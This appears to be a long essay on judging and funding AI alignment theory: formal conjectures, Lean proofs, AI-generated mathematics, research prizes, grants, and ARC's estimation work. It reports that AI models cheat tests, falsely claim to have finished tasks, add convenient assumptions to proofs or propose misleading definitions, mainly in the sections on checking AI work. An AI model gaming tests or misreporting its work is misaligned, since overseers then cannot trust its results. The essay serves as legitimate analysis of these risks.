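In August 2025 they announced that they had proved it themselves, with C = 9, and closed the bounty. In their post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they predicted that the result would be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Readers congratulated them. One, who admitted to having read only the recap, wrote a summary for a friend and shared it. Another had tried and failed to shorten the second half of the argument, and learned from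 this to test ideas before trying to prove them.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, and when it closed they decided to work through the proof for practice and improve the constant. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, then spent several days confirming it. The faulty step replaced Λ with a new value drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone, which Wentworth and Lorell had believed could multiply the errors by only a small factor. Harwood and Gillen found distributions for which it did worse, and with Lorell's help they strengthened these counterexamples until they showed that the factor could be arbitrarily large. Wentworth and Lorell marked the proof as invalid.

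This is the best evidence for the first claim in either case. Two people who were learning the subject disproved a result that its authors had called foundational, and the authors agreed because the counterexamples were conclusive. But this took days of work by people who had a reason to do it, and most readers had trusted the proof.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that the stochastic error is never much smaller than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A commenter gave a counterexample to this bound, in which two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities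 equal k.

Lorell posted a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. He declined to write it out in prose because he considered it too ugly. The proof gives C = 1771, applied to the sum of the three errors. Readers working with AI systems soon reported lowering C to 698 and then 96. Another reader reported that C must be at least 1.948, slightly more than the numerical searches had suggested.

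A universal constant exists, but nobody has shown that it is close to the 2 or 3 that the bounty asked for. A reader asked whether 500 would be materially better than 1771, and was told that a loose bound probably depends on mechanisms that explain little about the problem.

### What still needs an insider

Anyone who knows the mathematics and has the time can check a proof or a counterexample. People didn't need to believe in natural latents to find the false step, or in ARC's agenda to work on De Bona's amplification.

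Outsiders can't use the Lean file to judge whether the result matters, and people who know the subject disagree about it. Wentworth and Lorell called their result foundational in 2025. A year later, a participant who had spent many tokens on improving the new proof wrote that it had been a fun challenge but was not particularly important to the wider research programme compared with much else.

ARC's conjecture has the same limit. A complexity theorist can verify the theorem about wide networks but would have to ask ARC whether tanh networks are the right setting. Hilton knew what the conjecture was for, so he could say that an unconditional amplification would not much reduce his confidence in the principle, and he could say what finding would end that confidence. Irving's condition that a formal problem should come with an account of what it captures and misses would help by putting some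 of this knowledge in writing, but an outsider would still have to take the account largely on trust.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the accepted axioms. If the proof passes, a reader can skip it, whoever or whatever wrote it, but still has to look at the statement, the definitions it uses and any axioms the author has added.

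For a long proof, this saves a lot of work. Harwood and Gillen had to go through the 2025 argument line by line, while a reader of the 2026 version only has to study what it claims. Complete formal proofs also remove doubt about how much of an argument is valid. That doubt had earlier led one person to give up after spending about two weeks prompting another AI model to prove the same conjecture. The model claimed success, then found and repaired flaws dozens of times.

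Checking a proof in Lean does not show that the formal statement says what its author meant. One participant extended Lorell's result to more than two variables, checked the definitions and was satisfied with them. The proof was valid, but the participant noticed only afterwards that it covered "weak" natural latents, which can be recovered when any one variable is missing, instead of "strong" ones, which can be recovered from any single variable. The participant later proved the intended version too.

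ARC's conjecture could go wrong in the same way. If somebody formalised it with circuits made only of Toffoli gates, for which it is trivially true, an AI system could prove it almost at once. A formal refutation of the tanh conjecture as printed might only confirm the counting slip. A newspaper could report either result, backed by a machine-checked proof, as a solved alignment problem.

One safeguard is for two people to translate the idea separately. Before Lorell's post appeared, another participant had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand, and afterwards connected it to Lorell's proof with a little code. The participant also ran everything through a stricter checking program, and warned that AI systems sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier. Two independent translations are unlikely to contain the same slip, though a mistake in the original idea can appear in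 both. The method needs a second person who understands both Lean and the subject, and a small field may not have one for every conjecture.

### AI mathematics by October 2026

A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the mathematics was sound but not new.

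By mid-2026, AI systems were producing new results. When Resolution launched in June, it cited the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a dramatic example of mathematical research by frontier models. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n.

In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the solution took 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722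 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems posed to the model. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in complexity theory, the field ARC hopes to interest in its own conjecture.

Much of OpenAI's release of AI-generated proofs was unverified when it appeared. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Outside mathematicians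 could not have confirmed the main claims in a day, so the low number of withdrawals is little evidence of how many of the proofs are right.

Examining the whole release would take one person about 7,400 hours, or roughly four years of work, if every family of results took as long as the first natural latents proof. Lean can do much of this work for mathematicians, but it does not help them understand the arguments. Mint reports that some have questioned whether the papers are clear enough for others to build on.

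Mathematicians have discussed established problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture for years, so they would probably soon notice if a formal version said something else. A newly written alignment conjecture lacks this advantage because few people have studied it closely. As AI systems get faster at proving things, the risk shifts from false proofs to faulty statements that nobody has examined.

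AI systems can help with statements as well. In the discussion of Lorell's proof, a participant proposed a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must account for at least as much of the dependence between the variables as the stochastic one does. Another reader's AI system posted a counterexample. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and an unreliable copy is made of the result. A stochastic latent that reveals the toss 1% of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, accounts for 1% of the dependence and incurs 1% of the penalty for revealing the toss every time. A deterministic latent can't reveal the toss only some of the time, so to account for as much dependence it must incur at least the full penalty, which is a hundred times as large. The participant agreed that the stronger theorem was false and began looking for a weaker one. The counterexample was easy to accept from a machine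 because it is short enough to check by hand.

### Checking work that AI systems do

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people should be especially optimistic about automating research that they can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. AI systems could do a great deal of this work, and the results could then help people automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in his sense, because mathematics and experiment could test it.

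On this definition, turning a vague question into a precise conjecture makes some of the work easier to evaluate, because proving the conjecture is formal work. Deciding whether the conjecture captures the original question is still conceptual work, and may have been most of the difficulty all along. Carlsmith's plan could still succeed, but even a large number of proofs would advance it only as far as someone can vouch that the conjectures capture the original questions.

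*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how an automated programme might go wrong even if none of its AI systems is trying to sabotage it. Pfau and Irving, who favour precise conjectures, are among its authors. The paper contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a result about a measurable stand-in implies for the alignment of a more advanced system. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss.

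For a precise conjecture, the equivalent danger is that an AI system learns to propose definitions that are convincing but wrong. Lean would then certify proofs of theorems about the wrong concept.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. Machine-checking all ten proofs would not lower it. Formal theory may be especially prone to this problem, because results that build on one another share their definitions.

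Their evidence that AI systems produce misleading research comes mostly from coding and attempted proofs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They concede that people can easily catch many such errors now, so the argument depends on errors becoming harder to catch as the work gets harder. Lean largely addresses the concern about false proofs of a stated theorem, but not concerns about which theorem is chosen or what people conclude from it.

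Experimental work has the same weakness. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Resolution proposes to use proofs and experiments together to filter out false progress. Its founders say a proof is worth "a thousand experiments", but they add that their theories will be simplified models, so an experiment could always strengthen the confidence that a proof gives. Lean can verify the proof of a theorem that misdescribes how networks train, and an experiment can then reveal the error. Experiments can only do this where researchers can run them. For systems that nobody has built yet, someone has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions will still hold.

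## Judging theoretical work as a funder

Funders usually have to decide about research before it has produced anything to check, but they can look at what the same researchers have already proved. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried this with MIRI. Little of MIRI's work fell within an established academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy had found it hard to assess. It asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, then set up an extensive review of them.

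### The reviews of MIRI

Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to verify. The other was about computer systems that reason reliably about systems like themselves. Three of the five were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was logical induction, then an unpublished result that MIRI presented in person.

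Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant MIRI's research was to reducing risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made. Its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, considered both questions, and two of them reviewed each paper. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help assess progress. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, in particular how it was supposed to make AI safer.

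The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a system for checking proofs. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy had found it particularly difficult to find a qualified reviewer for that paper, which shows that very few people may be able to judge how good a result is, even when it is exact.

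The advisers generally didn't believe solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgement mattered most because deep learning is the method behind today's frontier models, and nobody could have inferred it from the theorems. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

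MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against MIRI. But a funder can't do much with a prediction that would explain a bad review either way. The selection of papers was also disputed. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute. A MIRI employee later complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI offered that was written for academic readers.

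Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers. Open Philanthropy thought that its own assessment might be wrong and that the field needed more researchers and a wider range of approaches. It also wanted to recognise MIRI for writing about the problem of giving AI systems the right values when very few others did, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. It thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

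### One favourable review

To define logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors at MIRI imagine a market with a share for each mathematical statement. The share pays $1 if the statement is proved true, and its price is the statement's probability. Every day a theorem prover publishes more proofs, and traders buy and sell, each following a strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market keeps charging 5 cents for shares in statements that a particular remote digit of pi is a 7, and no trader can compute these digits in time. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the shares pay 10 cents on average. A trader could then start with a fixed stake, reinvest the payouts, and make money forever, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant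 and his co-authors prove that prices meeting this one condition have many other good properties, such as becoming consistent with one another in the long run. They also give an algorithm that computes such prices, though it is far too slow to use.

In 2017, sooner than it had planned, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times the previous annual rate, and enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. By then it had also made more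 grants in the area, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

MIRI had already presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano during the first review. The new evidence in 2017 was the opinion of a reviewer whom Open Philanthropy respected. Precision helped because a researcher outside MIRI could study the definition and the theorems and judge their quality. But Open Philanthropy could not easily assess the mathematics without help, so it relied on the reviewer's standing as much as on the result.

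A funder that keeps consulting experts will eventually find an enthusiast, and Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen people. It partly allowed for this selection effect by drawing a modest conclusion. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, and it said it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on the strength of one review. The review made it more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

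### A prize for a theorem

MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions if it ever had more money than it needed for its staff. A prize spares the funder from predicting who will succeed. It also forces the funder to define success in advance.

In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. The agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove things about alignment. Entrants had until October 2023 and could choose from a list of topics, such as how an agent should learn when some mistakes are irreversible.

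An entry for the prize had to include either a new, relevant theorem that was difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. The second option would suit work like logical induction, where the definition is as much an achievement as any theorem about it. The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. The prize required a total of at least 12 out of 16, so an entry could reach the threshold with full marks from three judges and zero from the fourth.

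These rules define the scoring more precisely than the qualities the judges score. A proof is either valid or not, but "difficult", "unexpected" and "relevant" are matters of opinion, which is why ALTER needed four experts. To clarify the standard, ALTER listed published theorems and definitions that would have qualified when they were new.

ALTER received one entry, judged it insufficient, and kept the money. It spent little on the prize but also learned little about the agenda, since people may have stayed away because the problems were hard, the background took too long to learn, or $50,000 was too little to justify the risk. One reader wrote that they were far from good enough to contribute. ALTER mainly wanted to find researchers to hire, and it promised entrants no mentoring because it was looking for people who could work without much guidance. That must have narrowed an already small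 pool of potential entrants. The natural latents bounty was a hundredth of the size but concerned a single short statement, and at least two people planned to try for it.

### A prize for a score

ARC chose a contest target that lets it award most of the prize money without judges. In its White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened in May 2026, contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates the network's average outputs over random inputs. The programs may use any method, including sampling. The contest extends ARC's own research, which *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes as an early step towards doing the same for trained networks.

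AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, computes the score for each network as

mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B),

where C is the amount of computation the program uses and B is the limit. Lower scores are better. In the first full round, Phase 1, the limit was 272 billion arithmetic operations. A network 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep has about 2.1 million weights, and running it once takes about two operations per weight, so the limit allowed roughly 65,000 runs. A program that samples half as many inputs has twice the squared error but half the cost. Its score is therefore the same at any point between half the limit and the full limit. To do better, a contestant has to get more out of each run than random sampling does, or avoid running the network at all.

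The warm-up round used 8-layer networks. Phase 1 opened in June with 32-layer networks, and the total prize money rose to more than $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best scores over two phases earn $120,000 of this, including first prizes of $25,000 and $50,000. AIcrowd ranks teams by running their final programs on new networks, so tuning a program to the public examples gains nothing.

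The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards another $30,000 at its own discretion to the methods that most improve its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will probably read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, then look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas made the largest difference. It is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, or language-model code that nobody can decipher, though all of these can win the larger prizes.

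So ARC has split its money between scores, which it can measure, and useful ideas, which it rewards at its discretion. Its researchers hope that good scores on random networks will lead to methods for trained ones, but a contestant can score well without giving them any ideas for such methods. If ARC paid only for scores, it might buy a fast program and learn nothing from it. If it paid only at its discretion, contestants would have to guess what it likes.

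### What happened in Phase 1

The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and avoid sampling entirely. The best methods in Phase 1 tended instead to be variations on sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published write-ups with the help of a language model. Plain random sampling scored about 6.5 ten-millionths, where lower is better. The team Puffi scored 0.9 by running the network on a carefully arranged set of inputs, then correcting the average with a partial calculation from the weights. The correction cut the error by about 18%. Puffi's purely mechanistic entry scored 16.5, worse than plain sampling.

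This counted against ARC's expectation but did not refute it. ARC already knew that its methods work best on wide networks and break down with depth, and Phase 1 quadrupled the depth without changing the width. Its claim is also about the best possible algorithms, which contestants may not find in one summer. Still, a donor who had never heard of mechanistic estimation could have read the standings and learned of a result that ARC had not hoped for.

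ARC and AIcrowd then changed the networks. Those in Phase 2 are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says the change was meant to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This is reasonable if the purpose is to attract ideas about mechanistic estimation, but a mechanistic win in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence for ARC's bet than a win on the original networks would have been. AIcrowd also moved the closing date from 19 September to 17 October 2026, and according to a contestant, the winners will be announced on 15 November.

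AIcrowd counts operations with a special software library, and ARC warned from the start that this counter was "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the counts held in memory. The top two entries in the Phase 1 table had scores of about 0.001 and 0.015 ten-millionths, far better than the write-ups could explain. The organisers removed both. jamesrahenry notes that their removal left the scores unexplained, so outsiders can't tell whether the entrants had exploited the counter. In Phase 2, AIcrowd requires every computation to go through the counter, bans outside numerical libraries, and checks every entry automatically. A person reviews the doubtful ones.

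Judging the written work also takes a lot of effort. Contestants posted dozens of reports, one of them 82 pages long. In the discussion of *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, an organiser asked people to tighten and polish their write-ups by hand, because this would make them much easier to review. Language models had made it easy to enter and to write long reports, but ARC still has to work out which ideas are new.

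ARC also got some precise results that it had not asked for. One contestant, Kellen Heraty, proved a limit on sampling with a fixed set of inputs. For an idealised, infinitely wide network of the Phase 1 depth, no set with positive weights can improve on the best-known set of the same size by more than about 0.02%. ARC can check the proof without trusting Heraty, and can conclude that any larger improvement will have to come from something other than a better set of this kind.

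### Grants made on judgement

Most of the money for alignment theory does not depend on proving a theorem or reaching a score. The UK's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution is meant to fund more of the proposals that had already passed expert review, and that it will not influence the selection. The fund covers subjects from computational complexity to cognitive science, so its reviewers have to compare problems that can be stated with mathematical precision to others that can't.

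Such a fund can still use precise conjectures, since an applicant can offer to work on one and a reviewer can see what the offer is. Pfau's proposal to pay for many parallel attempts at a stated target needs little more than this. Reviewers have to judge whether the applicant has a good chance of making progress and whether the target was worth choosing, as Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2016, but they don't need to know whether the conjecture is true.

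The largest grant went to Resolution, which announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had awarded it $160 million. That is 320 times what the same funder gave MIRI in 2016. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

By Resolution's account, then, none of the money depends on settling a conjecture. Its case for funding did draw on precise results, but mostly ones from other fields. Its founders argue that frontier models can now make real progress in theoretical research, and that theory offers more ways to check such progress than experiments that only try to raise a score. The mathematics AI systems have produced is evidence for the first point, but it doesn't show that they can do useful alignment theory. Resolution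 plans to seek larger sums from other donors once it has shown success, and those donors will have theorems and experiments to look at.

A funder with a decade of experience in the field may already know the people and the arguments, so a six-week review can still be careful. Resolution's founders also believe that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, in which case a funder that waited for a theorem might get it too late. Not waiting makes it more important to choose the right people at the start, and precision helps least with that choice when an organisation is new. The grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other groups, so some of the strongest advocates of precise conjectures will soon have to judge other people's proposals.

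### Whether alignment fits a prize

In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2026) says prizes work well when the winner is hard to predict and a valid solution is easy to verify. He is hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how data centres use their chips, because engineers can specify in detail what it has to do. He is pessimistic about specifying a solution to the alignment problem, "or some narrow part of it", well enough for a technical prize. He also warns that a large prize with badly chosen conditions will lead people to meet those conditions without doing what the funder wanted.

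A proof or refutation of a precise conjecture is very easy to verify, especially if entrants have to submit it in Lean, but the second danger remains. The conjecture about tanh networks, as printed, appears to be false because of a slip in counting. A funder who had offered $50,000 to settle it would have owed the full amount to whoever found the slip. That discovery might be worth paying for, but $50,000 is a high price for it. ALTER's judges could have refused to pay for a result like this, but a funder who had promised to reward any valid proof or refutation could not.

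A 2022 contest covered two central alignment problems: how to stop a system from learning a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere, and how to build a system that lets people correct it. The organisers held a view similar to Delaney's. Machine learning researchers complained that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspicious to their colleagues. The organisers agreed that exact criteria would be better, other things being equal, but replied that many core problems had not been "sufficiently well-operationalized" for that.

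ARC's contest shows that some research questions in alignment theory can support a technical prize. But ARC chose a small part of its agenda, random networks, whose connection with alignment depends on a long chain of further steps. ARC could set an exact target because it had moved so far from the original problem, while the 2022 organisers stayed close to that problem and had to rely on judges.

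Delaney's other objections have fared less well. He expects prizes to discourage people from sharing their work, yet in Phase 1 one contestant built a strong entry largely from parts that other teams had published. AIcrowd's small prizes for community contributions may have helped, and Delaney suggests something similar. Austin, a commenter, replied to him that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of a large sum. ALTER's single entry fits this. Delaney also sees a financial advantage in paying late, because the funder can invest the money in the meantime and may later be able to use AI systems to judge the entries.

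### A conjecture that failed

Funders also need to learn when a line of research has failed, and ARC provides an unusually clear example. In December, ARC's *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on a conjecture meant to replace "mechanistic", the undefined word in the matching sampling principle, with an entirely formal property.

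The property concerns the total of an estimator's squared errors over all budgets. With t samples, random sampling has an expected squared error proportional to 1/t, so its total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 14 after a million terms and 21 after a billion, and has no upper limit. ARC conjectured that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic estimator keeps the total finite. This would be only a slight improvement on sampling, but AI systems could have searched for estimators with a finite total without understanding what "mechanistic" means.

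ARC worked on the conjecture for about six months, using around a person-year of effort, and found estimators with the property for several kinds of problem. Just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which makes the main one very likely false. Hilton and colleagues verified the counterexample in Lean. They released the original paper in roughly its existing form, announced that its main conjecture was probably false, and called the effort a "strategic mistake", even given what they knew at the time. They thought they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

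For a funder, the estimators are evidence of ARC's competence, and the note is evidence of its honesty, because ARC could have published the positive results and left out the wasted effort. The note also bears out part of Christiano's promise that ARC would find out early if its bets failed. A research group with a vaguer aim could have continued for years without anyone being able to identify when it went wrong.

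The same episode makes competence harder to judge from future results. When ALTER wrote its rules in 2022, a difficult new theorem was good evidence that its author was an able mathematician. By late 2026, it might mainly be evidence that the author had access to a good model. ARC has responded by putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, and leaving more of the technical problems for AI systems to solve later. A funder who follows the same reasoning would pay less for proofs and more for people who are good at choosing conjectures, the skill that proofs reveal least about.

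Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample has only slightly reduced their confidence in the matching sampling principle and in the feasibility of ARC's agenda. They may be right, since they found that the counterexample does not contradict the principle. A donor can have someone rerun the Lean proof, but that won't show how much the counterexample should reduce confidence in the agenda. To judge that, the donor has to rely on ARC, which is asking for the money, or find advisers who understand the agenda as well as ARC does.

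## Building on earlier results

Since 2022, ARC has published a paper on a general principle of estimation, a conjecture that grew out of that paper, and two sets of results from its work on the conjecture. If precise statements help results accumulate, readers should be able to trace how each of these works uses the earlier ones.

### The presumption of independence

There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many numbers x in the range are prime when x + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is, both would be prime with a probability of 7.85% squared, or 0.62%, which gives about 6,160 pairs.

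*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes that someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related should, by default, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

The guess can be revised. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections for 3, 5 and larger primes raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,140. The true count is 8,169. Some revisions are much larger. The first guess for x and x + 1 is also about 6,160 pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3.

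Mathematicians had long argued like this. Christiano and colleagues, who credit Terence Tao with stating the principle in much the same form in 2012, wanted to turn it into a program they call a heuristic estimator. It would always give a best guess and would revise it when people supplied arguments such as the one about even numbers, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

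They listed six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and given a proof that a quantity can't be negative, it should never give a negative estimate for that quantity. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also marked two properties as informal, because they could not define when an argument is irrelevant or when there is no reason to think that two quantities are related. The paper's main open problem was therefore not a precise conjecture.

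ARC's best candidate, cumulant propagation, appeared in an appendix along with the reasons ARC found it inadequate. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of X and Y and the covariance of Y and Z are both 0.9. A program that doesn't track the covariance of X and Z treats it as zero, and so estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. Finding an algorithm without this fault was ARC's priority in formalising the principle.

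ARC also had no accepted way to say how good an estimate was. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking covariances often gave much more reasonable answers than tracking means alone, but they could not justify even that claim formally.

### A standard to match

In the following years, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* continued ARC's search for properties of good estimators. ARC also studied how to estimate the chance of very rare outputs. According to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC found that methods that use a model's internals do this better than plain sampling, and then moved on to random networks and the matching sampling principle (MSP).

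The MSP concerns an architecture with learned parameters, such as multilayer perceptrons of a given size. The network receives a context and an input, and the task is to estimate its average output over random inputs for a given context. A sampler averages the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs, where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.01, it runs the network 10,000 times, and its typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

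As Neyman states it for the Alignment Research Center, the MSP claims that every architecture has an estimator that meets four conditions, whatever the parameters and the tolerance:

- It receives a string of advice about the network's structure, no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of parameters.
- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling would achieve.
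- It is mechanistic.

ARC added the contexts because the advice in its first attempt could simply contain the answer. If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, too many to write down, so the advice has to contain more general information about the network.

Neyman uses an example to explain why ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling. Suppose a circuit receives 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten, purely by chance. Good advice would identify the bits that matter but would not include the 49% figure, because that figure has no explanation. The estimator therefore has to check the settings one at a time, and if it has time for only half of them, it does only slightly better than a sampler.

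A second version of the principle adds that an explaining algorithm can find the advice. The algorithm watches the network being trained and builds up the advice along the way, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The MSP took mostly informal ideas from the 2022 work. Christiano and colleagues had distinguished deductive estimates, which work forward from a circuit's definition, from inductive ones, which observe its outputs and infer that some cause must exist. They admitted that they could not define the difference, and the MSP still expresses it with an undefined word, "mechanistic". The MSP replaces the six properties with a numerical standard. An estimator can meet this standard even if it sometimes gives a negative answer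 for a square, as long as its answers are close enough to the truth on average.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

Neyman wants to beat sampling for use in a training scheme where one program classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. To train the model to make catastrophes less likely, developers need to estimate their very small probability. He imagines learning from the program's internals that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model's structure can tell that they are independent.

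The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one by sampling, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately, a million for each.

A million runs give only a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million probability, since there is a 37% chance that the condition never appears. With 100 million runs for each of the three conditions, each estimate would typically be off by about 10% and their product by about 17%. That takes 300 million runs in total, whereas a sampler would need more than 10¹⁹ to estimate the probability of the conjunction as accurately.

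The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If two of them always occur together, the true chance is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Wrongly assuming independence is the same mistake as treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent when counting primes, but here it would make a model look far safer than it is. Independence therefore has to be established by analysing the model, not assumed by default.

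The example also exposes a weakness in the MSP's standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock to show that guessing zero for a very rare event already has a tiny squared error. Here that error is 10⁻³⁶. A sampler with N runs has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁸/N, so it does no better than the guess until N reaches 10¹⁸. A program that always answers zero therefore matches sampling at any feasible number of runs. Neyman hopes that an estimator able to match sampling everywhere will greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, but the MSP does not include that further claim.

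### Pushing a distribution through a network

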